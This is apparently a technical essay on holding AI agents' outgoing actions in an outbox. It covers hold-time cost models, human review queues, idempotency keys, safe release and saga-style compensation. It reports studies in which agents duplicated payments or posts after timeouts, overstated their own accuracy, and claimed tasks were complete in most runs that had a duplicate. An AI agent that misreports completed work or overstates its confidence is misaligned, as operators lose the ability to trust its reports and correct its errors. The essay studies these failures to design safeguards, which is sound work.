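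| Email, minute 20 | Gmail's 30-second undo window | No |
| Email, minute 20 | Bulk delivery scheduled for an hour later | Yes, the company can cancel until minute 70 |
| Announcement, minute 30 | A draft that a person must publish | Yes, until somebody publishes it |

With the right settings, the company could have used existing features to hold the deployment, the bulk email and the draft. It would have needed its own outbox only for the refund. That outbox would still be useful for the other three actions, because canceling them in three different systems takes time and somebody may forget one.

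Operators of agents have mostly chosen to hold actions until a person approves them, rather than for a fixed time, as OpenAI does for payments and bookings in Dots. GitHub's coding agent puts its changes in a pull request, a proposal that a person has to accept before the changes enter the project, so the hold lasts as long as the reviewer takes.

Fixed waits are more common for what agents bring in. GitHub's package firewall, introduced in October 2026, lets a company block brand-new npm versions before anyone installs them (Zorz, 2026, *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*). The restrictions cover AI coding agents as well as developers and automated build machines (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Puts a Firewall Between npm and Your CI Runners*). The firewall operates between the agent and the registry, so the wait applies even if the agent forgets it.

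Paterson plans two reviews of each contribution to Soapstones, a public collection of instructions that AI agents write for one another. Moderators look for attacks, which the agent's owner could easily miss. The owner separately confirms that the contribution may be published, since the agent could include a password by mistake and moderators could easily miss it.

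## Calculating how long to hold an action

Most existing holds have round lengths, such as 30 seconds or seven days, that somebody chose once for everyone. An operator who builds an outbox can choose a length for each kind of action. The best length depends on how much trouble the delay causes and how much harm it is likely to prevent.

### Writing down the cost

Suppose an action waits for a time h and then leaves, unless somebody has found a mistake and canceled it. The model needs five more quantities:

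- p is the probability that the action is wrong.
- L is the extra harm if a wrong action leaves.
- q is the share of errors that anyone could ever find by waiting or checking.
- F(h) is the probability that a findable error comes to light within time h.
- c is the cost of delay per unit of time.

The wait costs c·h whether the action is right or wrong. A wrong action still leaves with probability 1 − q·F(h), so the expected cost is

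C(h) = c·h + p·L·[1 − q·F(h)].

With no hold, the expected harm is p·L. Even an endless hold can only reduce it to p·L·(1 − q), because the remaining errors would never be detected.

Holding the action for one more minute costs c and prevents about p·L·q·f(h) of harm, where f is the density of F, the rate at which findable errors come to light at time h. When the best hold is neither zero nor endless, the two are equal:

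p·L·q·f(h) = c.

This gives the lowest cost only where f is falling. If nobody looks at the accounts until the evening, f is close to zero all day, so the operator should compare not holding at all with holding until the evening.

The model is an illustration with invented dollar figures. It leaves out false alarms and assumes that a mistake caught in time does no harm. No published work appears to calculate how long to hold an agent's outgoing actions this way, but the mathematics is decades old.

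### An email and a payment

The simplest assumption is that a hidden but findable error has the same chance of coming to light in every minute. Detection times then follow an exponential distribution with rate r and mean 1/r, and the density is f(h) = r·e^(−r·h). Putting this into the condition above and taking logarithms gives

h = (1/r)·ln(p·L·q·r/c).

If p·L·q·r is at most c, even the first minute of waiting does at least as much harm as it prevents, so the best hold time is zero.

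| | Email | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is wrong (p) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Extra harm if it leaves (L) | $200 | $5,000 |
| Share of errors anyone could find (q) | 60% | 80% |
| Mean time to detection (1/r) | 10 minutes | 4 hours |
| Cost of delay (c) | $0.05 a minute | $2 an hour |
| Expected cost without a hold | $4.00 | $25.00 |
| Best hold | 15.7 minutes | 3.7 hours |
| Expected cost with that hold | $2.88 | $20.33 |

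For the email, p·L·q is $2.40, the most that waiting could save. At first, each minute of waiting prevents 24 cents of expected harm and costs 5 cents. The ratio is 4.8, and multiplying its natural logarithm, about 1.57, by 10 minutes gives a hold of 15.7 minutes. By then, waiting has revealed about 79% of the findable errors. The remaining expected harm is $2.10, and the delay has cost 78 cents.

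### The same formula in software testing

Software companies have long had to decide when to stop testing a program and release it. Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, credit Okumoto and Goel with first treating this as a question of costs and benefits. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, restate the rule, citing Goel and Okumoto (1981), in *When to stop testing and start using software?* In slightly rearranged form, the best testing time is

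T = (1/b)·ln(a·b·(c₂ − c₁)/c₃).

In this formula, a is the expected number of faults, b is the rate at which testers find each one, c₂ − c₁ is the extra cost of fixing a fault after release, and c₃ is the cost of testing per unit of time. The product p·q takes the place of a, and the other terms correspond one to one. The rule also sets the testing time to zero when testing costs too much, and never sets it longer than the software's useful life.

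A company testing a program finds many faults and can estimate a and b as it goes. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) describes choosing when to stop as a sequence of decisions that also draws on past experience. A single refund doesn't provide a series of observations like this, so the operator has to estimate a and b from earlier refunds.

In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) derive a formula of the same form for how long a person should review an AI's draft. The review time is (1/κ)·ln(κ·K·π/θ), or zero if that is negative, where π is the risk the reviewer perceives, K is the loss if an error gets through, κ is how quickly review removes risk, and θ is the cost of the reviewer's time.

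Work on supercomputers suggests a way to choose a hold time without putting a number on harm. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues studied errors that corrupt a calculation without any immediate sign in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013). They showed that if the machine can keep every checkpoint, the mean time to detect an error has no effect on how often it should save. If it can keep only a few, an error may be detected after the last good checkpoint is gone, so they choose a saving interval that keeps this risk below a limit. An operator could similarly require the chance of a wrong email leaving, p·[1 − q·F(h)], to be at most 1%. In the email example, that takes a hold of 17.9 minutes. No hold could bring the chance below 0.8%, because 40% of the errors would never be detected.

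### When slower detection means a shorter hold

It seems natural to hold an action longer if mistakes take longer to show. In the payment example this is true only up to a point:

| Mean time to detection | Best hold | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | $9.00 |
| 2 hours | 3.2 hours | $15.44 |
| 4 hours | 3.7 hours | $20.33 |
| 6 hours | 3.1 hours | $23.13 |
| 8 hours | 1.8 hours | $24.57 |
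| 10 hours or more | None | $25.00 |

When detection is slow, each hour of waiting reveals few errors but still costs $2. Once the mean detection time reaches p·L·q/c, which is 10 hours here, waiting for somebody to notice an error is no longer worthwhile, and the company should spend its money on faster checks instead. Cutting the mean from 4 hours to 2 saves $4.89 per payment, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. Huang and Lyu similarly weigh the cost of new software testing tools against the repairs they avoid after release.

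The result assumes that the harm is fixed once the action leaves, which is roughly true of an email. A faulty deployment, however, does more harm the longer it runs. If it does g dollars of harm per hour until somebody discovers the fault, the best hold is (1/r)·ln(p·q·g/c), and slower detection makes the hold longer. The hold ends when enough time has passed without bad news that the expected hourly harm has fallen to the hourly cost of delay.

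### Waiting for a check to finish

*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) distinguishes delays of a fixed length from delays that last until another agent responds. The calculation so far covers fixed delays, or passive holds, in which the only evidence that an action is sound is that no one has reported a problem. If the delay lasts until another agent checks the action, the operator gets that agent's answer as evidence.

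Suppose a check takes a fixed time d and finds a share q of the errors when it finishes. Waiting costs c·d + p·L·(1 − q), and releasing the action immediately costs p·L. The operator should therefore wait if

c·d < p·L·q

and otherwise not hold the action at all. A partial wait would pay for delay without learning anything. If running the check also costs money, that cost belongs on the left side.

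For the payment, a check of up to 10 hours is worth waiting for. A four-hour check lowers the expected cost to $13.00, with $8 from delay and $5 from harm that nobody could have found. The passive hold with a mean detection time of four hours cost $20.33. The $7.33 difference equals the passive hold's delay cost. Under exponential detection, the best passive hold always costs more than a check that takes the mean detection time, and the difference is the hold's own delay cost, c·h.

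All this assumes the action is worth taking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* adds the option of declining. As the possible harm grows, the best decision can change from acting immediately, to checking first, to not acting. A check has value only if its result could change the decision. In the payment example, the company should decline to send the payment if completing it is worth less than $13 to the company, even with the four-hour check available.

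The paper also tested a gate that chooses its checks according to the action. On 640 simulated tasks, this gate spent 33.9% less on checks than a version that had the same information but used a fixed selection of checks. By the paper's measure of the gate's decisions, neither version approved a harmful action. The experiment did not include any penalty for delay.

### Errors that take far longer than usual to show

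Under the exponential assumption, very late discoveries are rare. In the email example, half of the findable errors are discovered within 6.9 minutes, and only one in 400 is still hidden after an hour. Real delays may have a heavy tail, with a substantial share of errors taking many times longer than usual to appear. Huang and Lyu use data from a military command system in which testers removed 136 faults in 21 weeks, and the total reached 188 after three and a half years.

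If the time to find an error follows a simple heavy-tailed distribution with median s, a share s/(s + h) of the findable errors is still hidden after time h. The best hold is then √(p·L·q·s/c) − s, or zero if that is negative. With the same median of 6.9 minutes, about 10% of the findable errors are still hidden after an hour.

| Harm from a wrong email | Best hold, exponential | Best hold, heavy tail |
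|---|---|---|
| $200 | 15.7 minutes | 11.3 minutes |
| $20,000 | 62 minutes | 2.9 hours |

The heavy tail shortens the hold when the harm is small, because catching the late errors isn't worth the delay, and lengthens it when the harm is large enough to justify waiting for errors still hidden after an hour. An operator with only a few days of records can't easily tell the two distributions apart, which matters little for the $200 email but a lot for the $20,000 one. The same difficulty affects waiting after a timeout. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, even an hour was too short when delays had a heavy tail.

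### Deadlines

If an action has a deadline and detection is exponential, the operator should hold the action for the calculated time or until the deadline, whichever comes first. A short deadline may still preserve most of the benefit. If the payment must leave within two hours instead of the ideal 3.7 hours, the expected cost is $21.13, and the company keeps over 80% of the saving.

A deadline matters more when a check can't finish in time. Suppose the payment is due in two hours and the check takes three. Waiting costs $6 in delay plus any late fee, and the check would prevent $20 of expected harm. Waiting is therefore better than sending the payment immediately if the late fee is below $14.

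*SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on agents, sets a stricter limit for actions that need a person's decision. Each action has a reversibility window, the time before it becomes harder or more expensive to undo. If no reviewer can decide within that window, the system must deny the action, because approving by default would make human oversight a formality whenever reviewers were busy.

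Denial is a sensible default for a mass email, which can go out tomorrow. But for a fix to a security hole that attackers are already using, denial may do more harm than a mistaken fix. The operator should compare the expected harm from acting without a check, p·L, with the harm from not acting, and record the choice for each kind of action before a deadline arrives.

### Too few reviewers

When people do the checking, d includes the time an action spends in their queue. *SARC* gives the standard formula for a team of n reviewers:

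expected wait = P/(n·μ − λ).

Here λ is the rate at which requests arrive, μ is the rate at which one reviewer finishes them, and P is the chance that a request has to wait. The formula assumes random arrivals and variable review times.

If the manager who gets eight requests an hour takes an average of five minutes per review, an email leaves after about 15 minutes. That delay costs 75 cents, less than the $2.40 of expected harm that the review could prevent if it finds the same 60% of errors. If the average review takes seven minutes, the email leaves after about 105 minutes. The delay then costs $5.25, so the company would do better to send the email without review. Adding a second manager would reduce the wait before a review starts from 98 minutes to two.

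The company could instead review fewer actions. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a busy reviewer should skip more of the lower-risk drafts, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In their numerical example, when risky drafts become more common, the reviewer has more to check, and the lowest risk that justifies a review rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. Many drafts therefore go unchecked during the riskiest periods.

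Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, reach a similar rule for automated decisions. A person should review a case if the expected loss from automating it is at least the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay to other cases, so the threshold rises with the backlog. They also prove that if cases that safety rules require people to review arrive faster on average than people can finish them, either the queue grows without end or some of those cases go unreviewed, whatever the threshold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that once reviewers reach their maximum load, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

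When nobody has time to review an action, Bartolucci and Vivo's rule lets it through, but *SARC* denies it. The model supports letting it through when p·L is below the loss from not acting. When p·L is higher, the action should stay in the outbox.

### Work that has to be thrown away

An agent that keeps working while an action waits may build on a mistake. Suppose it does $1 of work per minute while the email waits, and the company discards that work if it cancels the email. Real mistakes add only about 6 cents to the expected cost, because the company catches a mistake in fewer than one email in 100. Even that figure is too high if the company would have discarded the work anyway when it found the mistake after release.

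False alarms can cost much more. If the company wrongly cancels 5% of the correct emails at the end of the hold, it loses another 77 cents in discarded work, and the saving from the hold falls from $1.12 to about 29 cents. An operator should count wrongful cancellations as well as missed errors when deciding whether a check is good enough to justify a hold.

The agent can also waste less work by choosing more carefully what to do. *LazyAgent* (2026) simulates a program with four possible irreversible orders, each of which requires 20 units of investigation. When authorization was refused, programs that had prepared all four orders had used 81 units, while one that investigated only what it needed had used 21. During a hold, an agent should likewise prefer work that will be useful whether or not the action goes ahead.

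### When one mistake affects a whole batch

If 100 emails depend on the same belief, they are either all correct or all wrong, so p stays at 2% while L rises from $200 to $20,000. If the delay still costs 5 cents a minute for the whole batch, the best hold rises from 15.7 to 62 minutes. Harm may also grow faster than the number of recipients, because hundreds of wrong emails could attract reporters as well as annoy customers.

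But delaying 100 emails may also cost 100 times as much. The best hold is then still 15.7 minutes, because it depends only on the ratio of harm to the cost of delay. The saving for the batch grows to about $112, which may be enough to pay for a check that is not worthwhile for a single email.

A hold can create a batch too. If an outbox collects emails all morning and releases them at noon, a shared mistake reaches everyone before the first recipient can complain. An operator can avoid this by spacing out the releases.

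### If the estimates are wrong

Nobody knows p or L exactly. If the operator estimates their product at k times its true value, and the resulting hold is above zero, the extra expected cost is

(c/r)·(ln k + 1/k − 1).

If the hold comes out at zero, the company loses the whole saving instead.

| Estimate of p·L | Email hold | Extra cost | Payment hold | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the true value | None | $1.12 | None | $4.67 |
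| Half | 8.8 minutes | $0.15 | 0.9 hours | $2.45 |
| Correct | 15.7 minutes | – | 3.7 hours | – |
| Double | 22.6 minutes | $0.10 | 6.4 hours | $1.55 |
| Ten times | 38.7 minutes | $0.70 | 12.9 hours | $11.22 |

In both examples, doubling the estimate does less damage than halving it, which is a reason to err slightly toward a longer hold. But a tenfold overestimate would raise the payment's expected cost to $31.55, more than the $25 without any hold. This is possible because an overestimate can add any amount of delay, while an underestimate is at worst as bad as having no hold.

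An estimate of p based on an agent's own confidence can be far too low. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from their decisions. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The most confident model's estimate thus implied an error rate of 3%, when its actual rate was at least 20%. An underestimate that large would remove the hold in both examples. Newer models may estimate their accuracy better, but operators still need to compare those estimates with the results.

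DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained one model to weigh how bad a mistake would be against how much trouble it would be to ask a person. It made nearly perfect choices when told how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that information, it chose correctly only about 84% of the time, partly because it made up accuracy figures. The model learned the rule easily but still needed a reliable estimate of its accuracy from another source.

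Overestimating q is just as serious. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error, but that anything flagged a problem in only 31%. If the operator set q at 0.72, the payment's hold would be 3.2 hours. At 0.31, it would be zero. An operator should base q on how often errors are noticed, even if evidence of them is available more often.

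### A hold for each of the release agent's actions

Suppose the release agent misreads billing logs 5% of the time, and 60% of the misreadings can be found. Without a dedicated check, somebody notices these after an average of eight hours. The harm and delay figures are guesses a manager might make in advance.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Cost of delay per minute | Best passive hold | Longest check worth waiting for |
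|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy the new version | $2,000 | $0.50 | None | 2 hours |
| Refund $480 | $480 | $0.02 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours |
| Email 1,200 customers | $20,000 | $0.50 | 7.3 hours | 20 hours |
| Post the announcement | $10,000 | $0.10 | 14.7 hours | 50 hours |

Delaying the deployment does a lot of harm because, if the agent is right, the shop is still charging people twice. The passive hold for the deployment is therefore zero, and the faulty version would leave at minute 5. The other three actions would still be on hold when the accountant discovered the mistake at minute 40.

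The 20-minute bank comparison is well within the limit for every action. If it starts at minute 0, the company should hold the deployment for 15 minutes and the refund for 8. The email and the announcement need no extra wait.

If the comparison catches the same 60% of misreadings, it prevents about $974 of expected harm. The delay costs less than $8 and the accountant's work costs $40, so the net saving is about $927. The best passive holds would save about $305.

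Now suppose the accountant has gone home and the comparison would take 18 hours. The email and the announcement should still wait for it, but delaying the deployment and the refund that long would cost more than the comparison is worth. The company could hold the refund for 3.2 hours in case somebody notices a problem, and run the new version on one server while keeping the old version on the rest.

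## Releasing a held action once, and only if it is still right

When a hold ends with no reason to cancel the action, the outbox has to send the action and record that it has done so. If a crash falls between these two steps, the action may be repeated after the restart if the outbox sends first, or never sent if it records first. A timeout can cause the same problem without a crash. If the outbox sends a refund request and gets no response, the payment service may or may not have issued the refund. Resending the request may refund the customer twice, but not resending it may leave the customer without a refund.

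A long hold adds another difficulty, because an action that was right when the agent requested it may be wrong a few hours later.

### What the outbox does after a crash

The transactional outbox, which saves each change and the message about it in one database transaction, removes part of the doubt. Richardson (2025), in *Pattern: Transactional outbox*, describes a version in which a separate program, the relay, sends the saved messages in order and records each successful send. The sample code in AWS's *Transactional outbox pattern* records a send by deleting the message from the table.

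If a crash interrupts the transaction, the database keeps neither the change nor the message, so the relay sends nothing. If the crash comes after the transaction but before the send, the message is still in the table, and the relay sends it after the restart. If the crash comes after the send but before the relay records it, the table still lists the message, so the relay sends it again. The pattern therefore sends each message at least once, and possibly twice. Richardson and AWS both rely on the receiver to handle repeats by tracking the messages it has processed.

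After a crash, *Cordon* resends a dispatched action only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise it leaves the entry for audit or repair. Zhang's Agent libOS likewise never treats a missing reply as evidence that nothing happened. Both systems avoid sending an action twice, but some actions may never take effect unless somebody follows up.

### How an idempotency key works

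With an idempotency key, the outbox can retry without knowing what happened to the first attempt:

1. The outbox creates a key for the action and saves it before the first attempt.
2. It sends the request with the key.
3. The service looks up the key. If the key is new, the service carries out the action and stores the result under the key.
4. If no answer arrives, the outbox sends the same request with the same key.
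5. The service finds the key and returns the stored result without acting again. If the first request is still running, the service treats the two as one. If the key is the same but the details differ, it rejects the second request.

Services don't keep keys forever. The business tools in Pan and Hou's *Agent-First Tool API* store a key for 24 hours by default. After that, a retry looks like a new request.

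*Nexus* (2026) tested crashes that occurred after an outside service had acted but before the agent had recorded the action. It ran a six-step task six times under each of four recovery methods. All 24 runs produced the correct final output, but the service recorded 174 effects when only 144 were needed. The method that combined the agent's own log with a service that recognized repeated keys produced none of the 30 extra effects.

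A key prevents repeats but may leave it unclear whether the action took place. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) caused crashes and repeated deliveries in 200 trials on each of two operating systems. The complete system, which combined keys with a saved log of actions, never repeated an effect, while simpler versions repeated effects in 117 of the 200 trials. When Xu switched off the step that checks with the service what happened, nothing ran twice, but in all 100 trials with a crash after the effect, the system could not determine whether the action had taken place.

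The complete system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. Xu replayed saved model replies in the test, so the slowdown would matter less for an agent that waits several seconds for each reply.

This works only if the service accepts keys and the caller sends them. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a checkout service that requires a key through its ordinary web interface. The interface for agents, which uses the Model Context Protocol, has a field for the key but does not require it. An agent can therefore send a valid request without a key, and if that request arrives again, the service has no safe way to recognize it as a repeat.

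### When the model writes a new request

An ordinary program retries by sending the same request again, but an agent's model may write a new one. *ACRFence* points out that an agent restored from a checkpoint may produce a slightly different request, which the service then accepts as new. If the model also generates a new idempotency key, the key won't stop the service from repeating the action.

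*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write short programs containing several calls to outside services. When a program failed partway, some of its calls had already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrote the program and ran it again. The researchers estimate that about one recovery in four left harm behind. Of the 30 harmful recoveries in their sample, 20 repeated an effect, and the rest deleted something or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The estimate comes from simulated applications and mostly older models.

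Having a model supply its own identifiers in 17 cases did not noticeably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier. In another experiment cited in the same paper, agents changed their keys in 29 of 66 recoveries after a crash.

The way a prompt describes a key can affect a model's choice. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key for a timed-out request and a second key that would not protect it. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

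Software could instead calculate the key from the contents of the request. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that this would have caught every harmful call in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But it would also have matched legitimate calls in 30 cases. For example, an agent that has emptied a shopping cart may need to add the same product again.

A better key names the intended effect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) gives the example of "refund:" followed by the order number. The operator still has to choose the name carefully, because a customer might be owed one refund for a double charge and another for a damaged item on the same order. If both refunds have the same key, the system refuses the second, which somebody will probably notice. If every attempt has a new key, the system may pay the same refund twice without reporting an error.

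The outbox should therefore create the key when the agent first requests the action, and the model shouldn't be able to change it. A restarted agent may request the refund again in different words, so the outbox also has to compare the new entry's order, charge and purpose with those of the entries it already holds.

### LIMBO's test of repeated actions

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (September 2026), Jiapeng Li examines whether the model, the software around it or the outside service should prevent duplicate actions. Li built LIMBO, which simulates six services: social media posting, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Nine models completed 25,930 runs, some of them inside three commercial agent programs.

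LIMBO interferes with a chosen call and hides its outcome. A request that never ran, one that ran but lost its reply, and one that is still in flight all produce the same timeout message. Li counted duplicates from the simulation's record of effects, so the results don't depend on what the agent reported.

| What really happened | What the agent saw | Duplicates by the six most capable models |
|---|---|---|
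| The service acted, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service acted, then reported a server error | Error | 8% |
| The request was still in flight and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

The models did well when a reply was lost because they usually checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again, though two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of these runs. The models checked partly because the prompt asked for every action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could resolve, mostly among the weaker models.

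The same careful check failed when the request was still in flight. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a post on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, did not find the new one and published it again. The original then appeared as well. All 123 runs in which an agent waited at least a minute before retrying still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents had waited out the service's documented delay for displaying new items, but they could not know how long the request itself would take.

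Agents made fewer duplicates when they could not check whether an action had already happened. For actions they could not look up, the most capable models asked a simulated human operator in 87% of runs, and 13% of runs had a duplicate. For actions they could look up, 28% to 31% of runs had a duplicate, because the models trusted a search that could not show requests still being processed. An operator should therefore not treat an empty search result as proof that nothing happened.

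When the network delivered a request twice, the six models produced duplicates at almost identical rates, because the agent saw an ordinary success and had nothing to investigate. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task. A company that relies on these reports would usually not know to look for a second payment.

### Why checking first is not enough

Li proves that this weakness does not come from careless models. The proof covers an action that has a new effect each time it runs and a service that does not accept keys. Suppose a recovery method relies only on what the sender can observe and always finishes the task within an hour if the first request never ran. In that case, it must send a second request within the hour.

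If the first request instead takes two hours, every search during the first hour gives the same result as before, so the method again sends the second request. The first request then takes effect as well, and the action has happened twice. The same argument applies however long the method takes to finish, since the first request could take longer.

A known limit on the time in flight would solve the problem, because the sender could wait it out before checking. Li measured what this waiting costs when requests take anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours:

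| Method after a timeout | Runs with each action done exactly once | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the agent | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available on every action | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys, with a guard that attaches them | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

The guard is a small program between the agent and its tools. The times are simulated, and the exact percentages depend on the delays Li chose. When every late request took exactly 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave 99% success in under four minutes, slightly better than keys with the guard. Waiting therefore works well for services that publish a short limit on delays.

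It may also be acceptable for actions that can wait. At the two cents a minute assumed earlier, delaying the refund by another hour costs $1.20, far less than paying $480 twice. But an hour was too short for 18% of the delays in Li's test.

Across Li's wider set of faults, offering a key on every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The agents attached a key in 98% of runs without any guard. In 432 attempts, the agent retried a request still in flight with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 others, the first request had no key, and 68% produced a duplicate. In two others, the agent changed the key, for instance by adding "-retry1", and both produced duplicates.

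Li's agents, which could still see the original request, changed their keys much less often than the agents in the crash experiment that Trofimov and Novikov cite. An agent recovering from a crash may have lost the request, which is another reason for the outbox to store the key.

Other software between the agent and the service helped less. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends a layer that checks the outside state before it allows a retry. Li tested a version of this layer with four models. It changed their success rates by no more than three percentage points, because the stronger models already made this check themselves. Automatic retries that the model could not see reduced success from 72% to 50%.

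The guard did harm in one case where the services did not offer keys. After GPT-6 Sol was told that the guard would check before any retry, it asked the human operator less often, and its duplicates from requests in flight rose from 50% to 71%. The guard's check could not detect those requests either.

### Checking again before release

A key does not stop an outdated action. During a hold of several hours, a customer may change address, a supplier may change a price or a manager may withdraw the agent's permission. *Cordon* allows for this in its definition of a violation. If commit(s, t) means that effect s leaves at time t, the system has failed when, for some s and t,

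commit(s, t) ∧ ¬Allowed(s, C_t).

C_t again stands for the user's wishes, the agent's authority and the policy at time t. The action must therefore satisfy the conditions in force when it leaves the system, even if they have changed since the agent requested it. If Cordon crashes while checking a task, it starts the check again after restarting.

The conditions give the outbox a list of things to compare at release. This one is for the refund:

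| What may change | Example | What the outbox checks |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The bank has already returned the money | Whether the charge is still open to a refund |
| The amount | A colleague has refunded $100 | Whether the company still owes $480 |
| The recipient | The customer has closed the card account | Whether the payment can still reach the customer |
| Permission | The manager has barred the agent from issuing refunds | The agent's current permissions |
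| The user's wish | The customer has chosen store credit instead | Any newer message from the customer |

The last check is the hardest to automate. If the customer asks for store credit by phone and nobody writes it down, the outbox has nothing to compare the held action with. Cordon's 45 risky workflows don't test how well such checks work, because none of their five kinds of risk involves a wish or permission that changes while an action is held.

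Even a check made a second before release leaves a short gap in which the state can change. The service that receives the action can close this gap by doing the check itself. In LIMBO's ticket service, a request to change a ticket's status can include the status the sender expects to find. If the current status is different, the service refuses the request.

Approvals can go stale in the same way. Cordon ties each approval to one task, one action, one recipient and a period of time. When Zhang's system requires a person to approve the release of sensitive data, it ties the approval to the exact content and the versions of its sources, and the approval is used up when the action leaves. A manager who approves a $480 refund based on one billing log has therefore not approved a $580 refund, a second $480 refund, or the same refund after somebody has corrected the log.

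When a request times out, *KedgeFlow* (2026), a system for controlling companies' agents, treats the approval as spent while the outcome is unknown. Otherwise the agent could use it for another refund while the first was still in progress. The system also distinguishes a request that was never sent from one that was sent but had no effect, because the sender's own records can confirm only the first.

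Each entry should also have an expiry time, after which the outbox cancels the action and notifies someone. This time depends on how long the facts behind the action are likely to remain true. An offer based on today's exchange rate may last an hour, while a justified refund may be valid for weeks. Retries need a separate deadline, before the service deletes the key. If the service keeps keys for 24 hours, a later retry could pay the customer again, even though the refund is still justified.

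### The $480 refund times out

Suppose this time the customer did pay $480 twice. The release agent requests the refund at minute 12. The outbox creates a key from the order, the duplicate charge and the reason, and saves it with the amount and an expiry date. At minute 20 the bank comparison confirms the double payment. The outbox checks that the charge is still open, the customer still wants the money and the agent still has permission, then sends the request.

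A minute later there is still no answer. The outbox records the outcome as unknown, because "failed" would suggest that a new refund is safe. The amount the customer receives depends on what happened to the first request and what the outbox does next. The table follows Liu and colleagues, who consider a retry justified only if a valid key protects it or the sender has proof that the first attempt ended without effect.

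| What happened to the first request | Retry with the same key | Retry with a new key | Search, then retry without a key if nothing appears | Give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never reached the service | $480 | $480 | $480 | $0 |
| It is still in flight | $480 | $960 | $960 | $480 |
| The service paid, but the reply was lost | $480 | $960 | $480 | $480 |

Only the retry with the same key pays $480 in every row. At minute 22 the outbox checks that the refund is still valid, retries and gets a receipt. It then marks the refund as paid and can release the email that quotes the receipt number.

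If the payment service doesn't accept keys, the type of refund determines whether repeating a request is safe. LIMBO's billing service refunds a particular charge in full and refuses to refund it again, so repeating the request is harmless. But a tool that just sends $480 to a customer could pay them twice.

A change is harder to handle when it happens while the outcome of a request is still unknown. Say the customer calls at minute 21 to report that the bank has already returned the second payment. The outbox should not retry, because the first request may never have arrived, and the retry would then pay money the company no longer owes. It also may not be able to cancel a request that is already on its way. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking the original key with the service after such an interruption, and comparing the current state with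 the saved permission before continuing. If the service has no record yet, the outbox has to keep checking until the request can no longer take effect.

Correcting the amount causes a similar problem. If an accountant changes the refund to $460 after the timeout, the service will reject a request that uses the old key with the new amount. A request with a new key would go through, but if the original $480 refund also succeeds, the customer receives $940. The company needs to find out whether the $480 refund succeeded before it sends the new one.

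The email to 1,200 customers needs a separate entry and key for each recipient. If the mail service stops after 700 messages, an outbox with a single entry would have to either resend the first 700 or abandon the remaining 500. With separate entries, it can continue from the first message without a receipt.

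## Repairing the damage after an action has left

Some wrong actions will pass every check, and some actions, such as an urgent security fix, have to leave the system unchecked. If the company with the release agent holds nothing back, all four actions will have taken effect by the time the accountant finds the mistake at minute 40. The company can then only compensate for them with new actions.

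### Sagas

The theory of compensation comes from databases. A database normally locks the records that a transaction uses until the transaction commits, so a job that runs for hours blocks other transactions that need those records. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a job into a series of short transactions and letting other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole series finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

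Call the steps T₁ to Tₙ, and let Cᵢ be the step that offsets Tᵢ. As *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* explains, the saga then runs either as

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if it fails after j steps, as

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. In *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace describe a bookshop that takes a book out of stock, packs it while charging the customer, and then arranges a courier. If that last step fails, the shop unpacks the book and refunds the customer before adding the book back to its stock. If it updated the stock first and the unpacking failed, its records would list a book it could not sell.

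Unlike a rollback, a compensation leaves evidence of the original action. As Colombo and Pace point out, an account that has sent money and received it back differs from one that never sent any, even if the bank charged no fee. The system also can't just restore the old data. If a program reserves an airline seat and cancels an hour later, other passengers may have booked in the meantime, and restoring the old seat list would erase their bookings. The cancellation has to be a new transaction that frees one seat on the current list.

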